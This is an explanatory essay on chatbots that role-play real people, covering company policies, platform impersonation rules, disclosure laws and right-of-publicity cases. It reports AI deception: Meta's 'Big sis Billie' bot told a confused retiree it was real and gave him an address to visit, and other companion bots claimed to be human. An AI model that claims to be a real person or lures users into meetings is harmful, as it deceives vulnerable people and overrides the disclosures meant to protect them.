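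The rules are stricter for teenagers. Since December 2025, the Model Spec has required the model to refuse sexualized immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17. The usage policies also forbid "underaged sexual or violent roleplay".

Meta, by contrast, allows adults to have explicit conversations with Muse, its personal AI agent. *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026) summarizes the terms, which Meta last updated on September 8. Users must be at least 18 and may not use Muse for non-consensual intimate imagery or sexual material involving minors, or to violate other people's privacy or intellectual property. After a WIRED reporter got Muse to write explicit messages, Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said that adults could choose such conversations and that the company did not block what it considers lawful adult behavior.

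Loupia (2026), in *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos*, reports that creators who sell sexual content under their own names complained of a double standard, because Meta allows its AI to send sexual messages but has repeatedly restricted their Instagram accounts. Another Meta spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, replied that an adult's private chat with an AI is different from promotion on a social network. Anyone who posts Muse's output on Instagram has to follow Meta's rules there, which restrict explicit sexual language and AI-generated nudity. But this distinction does not help creators who object to being the persona in somebody's private chat.

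xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has also taken a permissive approach. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* of December 2024, which the company has since replaced, let people use the service as they saw fit provided that they obeyed the law, did not harm people and respected xAI's guardrails. It gave violations of intellectual property law as one example of what was forbidden. That wording cannot settle what Grok or its companion characters may do now, though TechSpot still describes Grok as famous for its "Spicy" mode and looser limits.

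A provider that forbids only violations of privacy or intellectual property leaves much of the decision to the law. The singer first has to know whether a private chat violates either, and the answer may depend on where she lives.

### The five cases under three companies' rules

The table applies the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's Muse to the five test cases. The OpenAI column combines the usage policies with the Model Spec, and the Muse column is based on 林's summary of the terms and Meta's public statements. "No answer" means that the wording of the rules does not settle the point.

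| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta's Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private romance | Non-explicit romance: no rule against it. Explicit text: model should decline; no answer on whether the user breaks the rule on "non-consensual intimate content" | Non-erotic romance: no rule against it. Erotic chat: forbidden | Sexual chat allowed for adults; no answer on personas of real people |
| False identity | Forbidden as impersonation | Forbidden as impersonation; bot must also disclose that it is an AI | No answer on impersonation |
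| Ex-partner bot | Probably forbidden as unauthorized profiling; model should decline explicit replies | No answer on reusing her messages; erotic chat forbidden | Privacy violations forbidden; no answer on whether this is one |
| Licensed clone | Allowed if disclosed and not explicit | Allowed if disclosed and not erotic | No answer |
| Labelled parody | Probably allowed, though the policies have no exception for parody | Allowed if clearly disclosed, with limits on humiliation and election content | No answer |

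Some cells in the Muse column are blank because Muse is a personal agent, while the false-identity bot, the licensed clone and the parody are all characters that someone offers to the public. The ban on "direct impersonation" that Meta described in 2025 applied to its bot-building tool.

Even for a licensed clone, the depicted person's permission changes little once a chat becomes sexual. Anthropic would forbid an explicit version of a creator even if she had signed a contract for it. OpenAI's rule on erotica is set at the system level, so a developer cannot switch it off. A company that wants to sell explicit clones has to use another model, such as a freely downloadable one.

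Anthropic gives the parody the clearest permission, but the parody must also follow other parts of the same policy. Anthropic forbids humiliating individuals, which is roughly what satire of a politician often aims to do. It also forbids content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, including fabricated statements. The satirist's label should keep the parody within the second rule as long as it stays attached.

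OpenAI has no written exception for parody, but a clearly labelled parody bot is unlikely to mislead anyone about whether it is authentic. The Model Spec's rule against insulting people is a default that users can override by asking for mockery. Someone who makes a bot satirising a politician is more likely to break OpenAI's ban on political campaigning, especially if they work for the politician's opponent.

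### The gap: private, text-only role-play of a real adult

Suppose the private romance turns sexual but stays in text. Nobody is deceived, and there is no realistic face or voice. The Model Spec forbids depicting non-consensual sex, but in the script the singer consents. Because the rule applies only to what happens in the scene, it doesn't cover the real singer's lack of consent.

OpenAI and Anthropic would still want to stop the explicit version, but only because of their general rules against erotica, which would apply even if the singer were invented. She could lose that protection if those rules were dropped. If OpenAI revived adult mode, her protection would depend on whether "non-consensual intimate content" includes text. The general rule is already gone for Muse. If the romance never becomes explicit, none of the three companies has a rule that clearly forbids it.

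The companies could close the gap with a rule like the ones they already have for minors. OpenAI forbids sexual content involving minors "whether fictional or real", at the root level. Anthropic forbids sexualizing them "in fictional settings or via roleplay". Both rules apply even without a picture, a cloned voice or a deceived user. A similar rule for adults could forbid sexual role-play as an identifiable living person who has not agreed to it, in text as well as in images.

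One reason to hesitate over such a rule is that people disagree about whether a text that nobody else sees harms anyone. OpenAI says that it imposes hard rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it considers them necessary. Models would also struggle to apply the rule to private people. OpenAI points out that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what will happen to its output. A model also can't tell whether "Anna from work" exists, let alone whether she has agreed. This is a good explanation for why no rule protects the ex-partner or the colleague, but a weak one for the singer, because a model that can play her from her name alone has already identified her.

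## Does a label saying "AI" or "parody" prevent deception?

Most social platforms' rules on impersonation depend on whether an account could fool people. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* forbids unauthorized impersonation that may mislead viewers in a way that could harm the YouTube community. X's *Authenticity* policy (2025) forbids impersonating others "to deceive". Both companies allow accounts by fans and satirists who make clear that they are not the person they depict.

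X has the most specific requirements. A parody, commentary or fan account must display X's label for such accounts, use a different picture from the one used by the person it depicts, begin its name with a word such as "parody" or "fan", and repeat such a word in its profile. It must also exist to discuss, satirize or share information. Putting the word first presumably keeps it visible when an app shortens a long name, but it won't help the satirist in the labelled-parody case if someone crops the name out of a screenshot.

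YouTube requires fan channels to identify themselves as such in their name or handle. It also says that creators should disclose their use of AI, but that doing so is "not a free pass" to impersonate anyone. Its examples of forbidden content include a video that uses AI to make a famous person appear to be taking part willingly.

Under Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* policy, an account impersonates someone if it uses their name, image or likeness to deceive others, or if it speaks in their voice without authorization. The second test doesn't mention deception, and the policy states no exception for parody. Read literally, that test would rule out nearly every unlicensed celebrity persona, whatever its label. But Meta's spokesman told Reuters in 2025 that celebrity bots were acceptable if labelled as parody, so the company evidently did not apply the test to bots that way.

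### Why rules for accounts fit chatbots badly

A moderator can judge an ordinary account by its name, picture and posts. A persona bot also has a name and picture, but the model generates its most misleading statements in conversations that moderators may never see. If X's four labelling conditions applied to the false-identity bot, its creator could meet all of them and the bot could still tell a user that it really was the singer. Meta's celebrity bots have made such claims.

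It is also hard to say who has the "aim to deceive" that Meta's first test requires. A creator who puts "parody" in a bot's name may not want to fool anyone, and the model may generate claims to be real because they fit the character. YouTube's wording suits chatbots better here, since content can mislead viewers whatever its maker intended.

In November 2026, Phillips, a technology law scholar at the University of Leicester, asked bots on several companion sites whether they were human. Phillips's article in *The Ticker Tape* reports answers from seven bots, five of which said they were human or "mostly" human. One of the five was an Oscar Wilde persona on Character.AI. Two bots on Nastia gave opposite answers. The seven bots are not a representative sample, and none of them played a living person.

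Character.AI has said that it prominently tells users its personas aren't real people. That can be true even though its Oscar Wilde bot claims to be human. Few users will believe they are chatting with a man who died in 1900, so they have a reason besides the notice to doubt the bot's claim. A living singer could conceivably be answering messages, so the same claim is more believable from a bot that imitates her.

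### Copied jokes and no claimed identity

Rules that apply only when someone claims a false identity also miss people who copy someone without using her name. In October 2026, WIRED reported on AI-generated women performing real comedians' material on Instagram. Bot Mutiny's *Comedians Say Meta Allows AI Accounts Copying Jokes* (2026) summarizes the findings. An account called Aylen Skye, with 250,000 followers, had copied a joke by the comedian Julia Jasunas word for word, including the "ums" and "ahs". The video advertised a website that redirected to adult content.

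Jasunas reported the video for impersonation. She said Meta told her that the video broke no rule, because Skye was presenting the joke as its own rather than pretending to be her. WIRED found eight comedians whose videos AI accounts had copied, and all the accounts it flagged were still on the platform. Most of Skye's posts had an AI label, which correctly disclosed that the videos were made with AI but not that the joke and delivery were Jasunas's.

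In Marketplace's *AI pimping accounts are exploding on social media*, a reporter who had investigated similar accounts said that an AI influencer usually has a face that belongs to no real person, and that its maker may put that face on videos of five or six different women. Meta pointed to its impersonation rules, but it was often unclear whom the account was impersonating.

By Meta's reasoning, a bot called "Lena" could copy the singer's manner, history and favorite phrases without impersonating her, even though her fans might recognize her at once. JanitorAI's rule against lightly disguised streamers covers this kind of disguise, but a rule against misleading people about identity does not, at least if the bot never claims to be the singer.

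Instagram responded in November with a tool called Content Protection. According to The A.V. Club's *Meta announces "Content Protection" for comedians robbed by AI* (2026), the tool alerts eligible creators to videos that visually match theirs and lets them track the copy, add a credit link or hide it. Meta is also running a limited test to detect copied scripts. Visual matching would not find a text persona, which might imitate how a comedian talks without repeating any of their jokes.

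### "Big sis Billie"

The best-documented case of a label failing to prevent deception involves a persona that once depicted a celebrity. In the fall of 2023, Meta introduced Billie, a chatbot that gave advice in the role of an older sister and had an AI-generated likeness of the model and television personality Kendall Jenner. Jenner collaborated with Meta on the chatbot and appeared in a promotional video for it. Billie was one of 28 new AI characters, many of them affiliated with athletes, rappers and influencers.

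*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that Meta deleted these characters less than a year later but kept a variant, "Big sis Billie", on Facebook Messenger. The variant had a stylized picture of a different dark-haired woman but greeted people with the same words as the Jenner version.

Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighborhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening. His first message to the bot was the letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the bot began sending flirtatious replies. Bue addressed it as his sister and invited it to visit him, and it asked whether he was hinting at something more. He told the bot about his stroke and his confusion, and said he liked it. When it claimed to have feelings beyond sisterly love, he suggested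 that they meet first.

The bot offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. Bue said he could visit it instead and repeatedly asked whether it was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it replied. When he asked where it lived, it gave him a New York address and a door code and asked if it should expect a kiss.

His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and the police told the family they couldn't stop him. On the evening of March 25, 2025, he hurried off with a suitcase to catch a train. He fell near a parking lot at Rutgers University and injured his head and neck. He died on March 28, after three days on life support.

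A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the bot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the bot's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the bot's picture.

Bue's daughter, Julie, thought that he would probably not have believed a woman was waiting for him if the bot hadn't said it was real. Nobody can know whether she is right, given how confused he was, and the bot didn't directly cause his fall. But he had doubts and asked the bot whether it was real, which the labels were meant to make clear. The bot's reply was more recent, larger and more personal than the labels.

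Meta declined to comment on the death but said that the bot was not Jenner and did not claim to be her. This appears to be true, and a rule against impersonation would have helped little, because Bue thought he was talking to a real woman, not to Jenner. Meta's internal chatbot standards, which ran to more than 200 pages, did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings. Four months after Bue's death, Big sis Billie invited a Reuters reporter to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

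### What the law requires companies to disclose

Legislators have mostly responded to cases like this by requiring notices. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If such a bot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, its operator must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that it is artificially generated and not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The main duties took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

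The "reasonable person" test could be a problem for someone like Bue. A company could argue that most people would notice the letters "AI" and doubt an address like 123 Main Street. His family could reply that a blue check mark and a direct claim to be real would mislead many people. The duty to notify adults also doesn't depend on what a particular user believes, even when he has told the bot he is confused.

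SB 243 is stricter when an operator knows a user is a minor. The operator must then always disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, repeat the notice at least every three hours. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. The law limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a bot detects a threat of self-harm.

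New York requires reminders for adults as well. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), in force since November 5, 2025, requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction, though they need not give this opening notice more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Users can't sue under this law, but the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law doesn't define when one interaction ends and another begins, so it is unclear when the three-hour period restarts.

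Even if the New York law had covered Bue, it might have made little difference. He would have received a clearer notice than Meta's at the start. But his whole conversation with the bot was about a thousand words long, so a three-hour reminder might never have appeared, and the law did not require a reminder when he asked whether the bot was real. Neither state's notice rule forbids a persona from contradicting the notice.

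Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone reasonably well informed and observant. The information must be clear and must reach people no later than their first interaction. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date this duty starts to apply. Article 50 also requires disclosure of deepfakes, with a lighter form for evidently satirical or fictional works, but the Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio or video. A text-only persona of the singer therefore comes under the general duty to disclose AI, which doesn't require the provider to say that she isn't involved.

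China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft required providers to tell users prominently that they were interacting with AI, and to remind them again when they first used the service, logged back in or showed signs of depending on it too heavily. The service also had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Linking reminders to signs of dependence takes account of the fact that some users need them more than others, but the provider then has to monitor users closely enough to spot those signs.

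The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a rule that deals with false identity more directly. Since April 2024, the rule has banned anyone in commerce from posing as a government body or a business, or falsely claiming affiliation with one, where the lie is material, meaning likely to affect people's decisions. The singer is neither a government body nor, in the ordinary sense, a business. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, but it had not done so by the end of 2025.

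Under that proposal, a site could face penalties for charging users to chat with a bot that falsely claimed to be the singer. The FTC also considered making companies liable for supplying tools that they knew, or had reason to know, others would use for unlawful impersonation. The proposal would not cover the private romance, where nobody is deceived.

### Does knowing that it is AI change how people feel?

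Disclosure laws assume that people who know they are talking to a machine will respond differently. Experiments suggest that they do, but often not by much, and the effect depends on what researchers measure.

Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), in *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, had 98 people talk online about either their feelings or plain facts. They told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but a person wrote all the replies. Talking about feelings helped participants more than talking about facts, and it helped about as much whether they thought their partner was a chatbot or a person. A study this small could easily miss a modest difference, but there was no sign that the label removed the emotional benefit.

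Larger experiments have found that an AI label does make people feel less close or less understood. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, who received AI-written replies to their emotional experiences. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

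*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions, but only when labelled as human* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies in which a total of 492 people exchanged written answers to personal questions with a partner. On the more emotional questions, participants felt closer to the AI than to real people if the researchers had told them it was human. The AI lost this advantage when participants knew it was an AI.

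People can also believe a label without it changing how the message affects them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies and attributed them to an AI, a human expert or nobody. The arguments moved people's views by 9.7 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far their views moved. Policy arguments are very different from romantic role-play, but a user might similarly accept that a persona is AI and still do what it suggests.

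These experiments probably overstate what a typical label can do. The researchers told participants plainly who their partner was, and the partner didn't deny it. In Bue's case, the label was in small letters under a name, and the bot insisted it was real. The experiments also involved brief exchanges with strangers, so they can't show whether a label would weaken an attachment that has lasted months, or one to a singer the user already loved.

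### The user's belief and the depicted person's consent

A label is most useful to someone who would otherwise be deceived. A person who finds the false-identity bot through a search may avoid giving away money or secrets if he learns early that it is software, provided the bot doesn't then convince him otherwise. In the private romance and the ex-partner case, the user set up the persona himself, so he learns nothing new from a label.

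The subscriber to the licensed clone needs a more specific notice than "AI". That label is accurate, but it doesn't correct his mistaken belief that the creator sometimes reads his messages. Telling him that she never sees them would correct it, although the company may earn less from subscribers who know this.

A label can also help the depicted person, because readers who know that a chatbot wrote something offensive under her name are less likely to blame her for it. But she can still object that she never agreed to the role. The word "unofficial" on the singer's bot may even confirm that its creator knew the singer hadn't agreed. *Is This Real?* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the right of publicity as protection against the unauthorized commercial use of a person's name, likeness or voice. That authorization has to come from the depicted person, so a bot's creator can't supply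 it by adding a label.

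## Can a celebrity stop a chatbot through the right of publicity?

A famous singer can probably stop someone from selling access to a chatbot that uses her name in California, New York or Tennessee. Her claim is weaker if the bot is free, if it puts her in an obviously fictional world, or if it never names her. She probably has no claim against a fan who keeps the role-play private. Congress has never created a general right of publicity, so her options depend on state law, and the states protect different parts of a person's identity.

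### What the singer has to prove

California has two versions of the right. Under the one in Civil Code section 3344, the singer must show that someone knowingly used her name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without her prior consent, and that this injured her. The use must also have been on or in "products, merchandise, or goods", or to advertise or sell something.

Anyone who types the singer's name into a character definition uses it knowingly, so the commercial requirement is harder to meet. The words "on or in" apply only to products, merchandise and goods, and a chatbot subscription looks more like a service. The part about advertising and selling does cover services, so the singer's better argument is that the site uses her name to sell subscriptions.

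A claim is harder to make against a free bot on a site that earns its money from ads. Under section 3344, paid advertising does not by itself make the use of a celebrity's name commercial. A court has to decide whether the use was connected directly enough with the advertising.

California also has a common-law right of publicity, developed by judges. A plaintiff must usually show that the defendant used her identity, gained an advantage from it "commercially or otherwise", did not have her consent and caused her an injury. The words "or otherwise" could cover a free bot that brings its creator only followers, though it is unclear how broadly courts would read them. The singer can bring the statutory and common-law claims together, because the statute's remedies add to any others she has.

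*N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 51* lets people sue anyone who uses their name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice within the state for advertising or trade without written consent. A court can stop the use even if the defendant did not know it was unlawful, and a jury can add exemplary damages if the defendant knew. The same conduct is a misdemeanor under *Civil Rights Law Section 50*. New York's highest court has refused to recognize a broader common-law right, so a bot that merely reminds people of a celebrity is probably lawful there.

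### Evoking a person without her name or picture

In 1985 an advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want To Dance" in a Ford commercial, and her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The commercial did not use Midler's name or picture, and the agency had a license for the song.

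The leading decision on imitated voices is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), from the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California. The court held that Midler had no claim under section 3344, because the voice belonged to her imitator, Hedwig, and a "likeness" is a visual image. But it allowed her to sue under the common law. The holding covers only the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product.

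Four years later the same court went further in a case about Vanna White, the hostess of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Samsung had advertised its video recorders with a picture of a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry, standing beside the show's letter board. White had not agreed to the ad, and Samsung did not pay her for it.

The Ninth Circuit judges in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992) agreed that the robot was not White's "likeness" under the statute. The majority still let her common-law claim go to a jury, because that claim depended on whether Samsung had taken her identity, by whatever means. The majority wrote that if the law listed nine forbidden methods, a clever advertiser would look for a tenth. According to the University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity*, a jury awarded White $403,000 in 1994, and Midler received $400,000.

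The majority also quoted William Prosser, a scholar whose work shaped this area of law. He remarked in 1960 that someone might take a person's identity by impersonation, without using their name or likeness, but he knew of no such case. The "Lena" bot, which copies the singer without using her name, would come close to the case he described. Meta's reasoning about impersonation would allow the bot, but California's common law might not.

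Lena's creator would have some good counterarguments. Judge Arthur Alarcon, who dissented in part in White's case, found no California court that had protected "identity" apart from a name or likeness. When the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, Judge Alex Kozinski warned that the decision gave celebrities control over anything that reminded people of them. Midler and White also sued over advertisements for someone else's product, whereas Lena is itself the product people pay for.

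White could also sue for false endorsement under federal trademark law, which requires that people are likely to be confused about whether she endorsed the product. That claim fits the false-identity bot, which insists it is the singer. A clear label would help the bot's creator against a false-endorsement claim, but it would help much less against a publicity claim, which doesn't require confusion.

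### When an imitation becomes something new

Free speech is the main defense to a publicity claim, and courts disagree about how to apply it. Missouri's highest court has looked at whether a use mainly exploits someone's identity for profit. California courts use the transformative use test, which some federal courts outside the state have also adopted.

The test comes from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001). Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the drawing on lithographs and T-shirts. The court accepted that these were expression but ruled against him, because a work must add enough creative elements to be more than a likeness or imitation. It distinguished works that use a celebrity as raw material from works that are essentially imitations of the celebrity. It also suggested considering whether a work's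 value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If it doesn't, the work is usually protected.

A comic book passed the test two years later. The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter had sued over two villains called Johnny and Edgar Autumn, who had the brothers' long white hair but were half human and half worm. In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the Supreme Court of California protected the comic because it had turned the brothers into fanciful characters in a larger story.

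The video game cases are closer to a chatbot because the player controls what the celebrity's avatar does. The rock band No Doubt licensed its members' likenesses to Activision for the game *Band Hero*, then discovered that players could make the avatars perform other groups' songs and make the singer Gwen Stefani's avatar sing in a male voice. In 2011 a California appeals court allowed the band's claim to proceed. It reasoned that the avatars were exact copies of the musicians doing what had made them famous, even if players could put them in outer space.

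In 2013, two federal appeals courts reached similar results over Electronic Arts' college football games, which left out the players' names but reproduced their jersey numbers, heights, weights and home states. In the case of Ryan Hart, a former Rutgers quarterback, the company argued that users could change an avatar's appearance. The court replied that this option did not transform a realistic avatar of Hart playing football for Rutgers. Players including Sam Keller brought the other case, which *Trademark Law* (Beebe, 2016), a free casebook, places after White's in its right-of-publicity chapter. Judges dissented in both cases and would have considered the creativity of the whole game instead of one avatar.

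No Doubt's case is the closest match to a chatbot that plays a real singer as herself. Users choose such a bot because of who the singer is, and they can make it do things she never agreed to. Under the reasoning in the football cases, a bot that starts as a plain imitation isn't transformed just because a user might later turn the conversation into a vampire story.

The one real difference is that No Doubt's avatars performed rock music, as the band does, while a chatbot can have its singer text strangers, which she isn't famous for. A bot that gives her an invented private life adds something, and a court might see that as fiction. The argument is stronger for "CEO Jungkook", which makes a K-pop star the user's employer, than for a bot that simply chats as Jungkook. Neither changes him as much as depicting him as half worm would.

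### Is a chatbot's output protected expression?

The best argument for protecting persona bots is that people are allowed to write fiction about celebrities without their permission. In 2018 a California appeals court threw out a suit by the actress Olivia de Havilland over *Feud*, a television series in which another actress played her and spoke invented lines. The court held that the producers did not need de Havilland's permission, even though she was alive. A fan who uses a language model to write a singer's dialogue is doing something similar. He may have written thousands of words of backstory himself, and he reads the result as a story.

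Making a story interactive or charging for it does little to weaken its protection as speech. The US Supreme Court held in 2011 that video games are protected speech, and novels are protected even though publishers sell them. A politician who disliked being mocked could also use a rule that let celebrities ban conversations written in their names.

The celebrity could reply that no human chose the chatbot's words, so they are not anybody's speech. A federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, was at least open to this argument in May 2025. She declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at an early stage of a suit over the death of a teenager who had talked to a bot playing a fictional character. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule on the question.

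This is a risky argument for the singer, because people clearly do use models to express themselves. Her better argument is that the bot may replace something she could sell, even if its output is speech. In 1977 the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not shield a television station from a human cannonball's publicity claim after it broadcast his entire act. A bot that answers fans as the singer competes with a licensed clone she might offer for a fee, while a novel about her doesn't compete with her in that way.

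A celebrity's right-of-publicity claim seems strong against a paid bot that simply imitates her, but weak against one that puts her in an elaborate story. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that California's exception for entirely new work did not seem to cover Meta's celebrity bots, because they simply used the stars' images.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act and other state laws

*Is This Real?* notes that several states have updated their laws for AI, and that some have added criminal penalties. The best known of these laws is Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which took effect in July 2024. Tennessee already protected names, photographs and likenesses, and the act added voices. It covers a recognizable simulation as well as the person's actual voice, which avoids the problem Midler had with section 3344.

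The ELVIS Act also goes beyond advertising. Someone can be liable for making a person's voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that the person didn't authorize it, or for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. The law exempts news, commentary, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

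Since January 2025, Illinois's publicity law has also covered unauthorized digital replicas. It defines a digital replica as a convincing computer-made imitation of someone's voice, image or likeness in a sound recording or audiovisual work. The older part of the law is broader in that it covers the commercial use of any attribute that identifies a person to an ordinary viewer or listener. Indiana has long protected a person's "gestures" and "mannerisms" as well as their name and voice, so a lawyer there could at least argue that a way of writing is a mannerism.

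California revised its statute protecting dead people in 2025 to cover digital replicas, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state laws. Section 3344, which protects the living, still has its old list of protected attributes and does not mention simulated voices. The Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law*, citing Midler's case, reads "voice" in that section as a person's actual voice and not an imitation. But Hedwig, the imitator in that case, sang in her own voice, and a software clone built from a singer's recordings is arguably closer to the singer's actual voice. It isn't clear how a court would rule.

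### The NO FAKES Act

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal right that covers everyone, famous or not. It defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. The replica must be in a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which the person did not actually perform, or whose fundamental character has been materially altered.

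Making such a replica available to the public without permission would be unlawful even if nothing was sold. A separate rule covers products and services designed or marketed mainly to produce unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people. General-purpose voice software would not violate that rule, but a bot built to speak in one singer's voice might.

The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, biographical works with some fictionalization, and genuine commentary, satire or parody. The biographical exception does not apply if the replica gives the false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording. None of the exceptions applies to a replica that depicts sexually explicit conduct, so a satirist who clones a politician's voice would be in a better position if the dialogue is only flirtatious.

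A disclaimer that the replica was unauthorized or made with AI would also not be a defense. The sponsors, unlike most social platforms, therefore treat consent and deception as separate problems.

#### Notice and removal

A site that mainly hosts users' material would have to register an agent with the US Copyright Office to receive complaints. In her complaint, the singer would identify herself and the material, and state in good faith that it was unauthorized and that no exception applied. The site would avoid liability by removing the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The bill sets no deadline in hours. Section 3344 normally gives a defendant two business days, but only after a court orders removal.

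After a valid notice, such a site would also have to remove later uploads that match the replica's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies one particular file. This works for a fake song that people keep reposting, but it would do little about a voice bot, which generates a new recording with every reply. The singer would do better to complain about the bot itself as an unlawful product. But the duty to remove later copies covers only replicas, so she would probably have to send another notice if another user rebuilt the bot.

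A creator who thought the singer was wrong could send a counter-notice, but would have to sign it before a notary, under penalty of perjury, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site could restore the bot after at least 14 days unless the singer sued. Anyone who knowingly made a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as such a misrepresentation. The penalty should discourage celebrities from sending notices about obvious parodies, but few hobbyists would want to meet the counter-notice requirements to defend a chatbot.

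An individual who published an unauthorized replica would owe the greater of $5,000 per work or the singer's actual damages plus the resulting profits. A site that had made no good-faith effort to follow the system could owe $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. The bill does not define a "work", so it is unclear whether a voice bot's replies would count as one work or as thousands.

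The bill would replace some state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, but not claims that already existed on January 2, 2025. The ELVIS Act and the older rights in California and New York would therefore survive. The sponsors also classified the bill as an intellectual property law, which affects platform immunity.

#### Status in December 2026

Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn introduced this version of the NO FAKES Act in May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, according to a June 18 announcement from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). In *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, Manatt judged the bill closer to enactment than in any earlier session.

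On September 30, Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for the bill in committee. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he worried about free speech, including whether the bill might cover satire from *The Onion* or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

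There is no sign that the bill has passed since. If it doesn't pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Does a text-only persona fall outside these laws?

A chatbot that imitates a singer only in text falls almost completely outside the NO FAKES Act. Its messages might count as a "transmission", but they would still have to be identifiable as the singer's voice or visual likeness. A judge is very unlikely to read "voice" in the everyday sense of a writer capturing somebody's voice, because the bill puts the word next to sound recordings and performances. The Illinois definition and the new kinds of liability in the ELVIS Act have the same limit.

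A picture on the bot's page could bring part of the bot back under the NO FAKES Act. If the picture were a lifelike AI-generated portrait, the singer could demand that the site remove it. But the creator could avoid the federal law quite easily by substituting a cartoon, and keep the conversation that the singer objected to.

The older laws leave a smaller gap because most of them protect names. Fans can find a public bot through a search only if it uses the singer's name, and using her name commercially gives her a claim in California, New York or Tennessee. No statute clearly covers text that doesn't use her name, or text that nobody sells or uses to sell anything, though California's common law might cover some of it.

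In the private romance, the user sells nothing and shows the messages to nobody, so the singer could hardly prove the commercial use that the statutes require. She might argue that the company behind the assistant earns money from the chat, but it sells access to an assistant that can discuss almost anything, and it did not use her name to attract the subscriber.

### One bot under five laws

Suppose a creator publishes a bot under the singer's real name without her consent, with no picture, and charges $10 a month to chat with it. The bot's messages are flirtatious but not explicit. After ten months with 400 subscribers, the creator has taken in $40,000. He then adds a voice cloned from her interviews.

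| Law | Text only | With the cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| California section 3344 | Good claim, because her name helps to sell a service | Same claim; uncertain whether a clone is her "voice" |
| California common law | Good claim, which might survive a change of name | Stronger, by analogy with Midler's case |
| New York sections 50 and 51 | Good claim if this is "trade"; probably none without her name | Second claim based on her voice, even without her name |
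| Tennessee, with the ELVIS Act | Claim based on her name, if he uses it to sell or advertise | Additional claim for making a simulated voice public |
| NO FAKES Act, if Congress passes it | No claim | Claim over the voice; removal after notice |

Each entry in the table holds only if that law applies to the bot, which depends partly on where the singer lives and where people use the bot. The creator could also raise a free speech defense to any of these claims. In California, that defense is weak if the bot simply chats as the singer herself, for the same reasons that the band No Doubt won its case.

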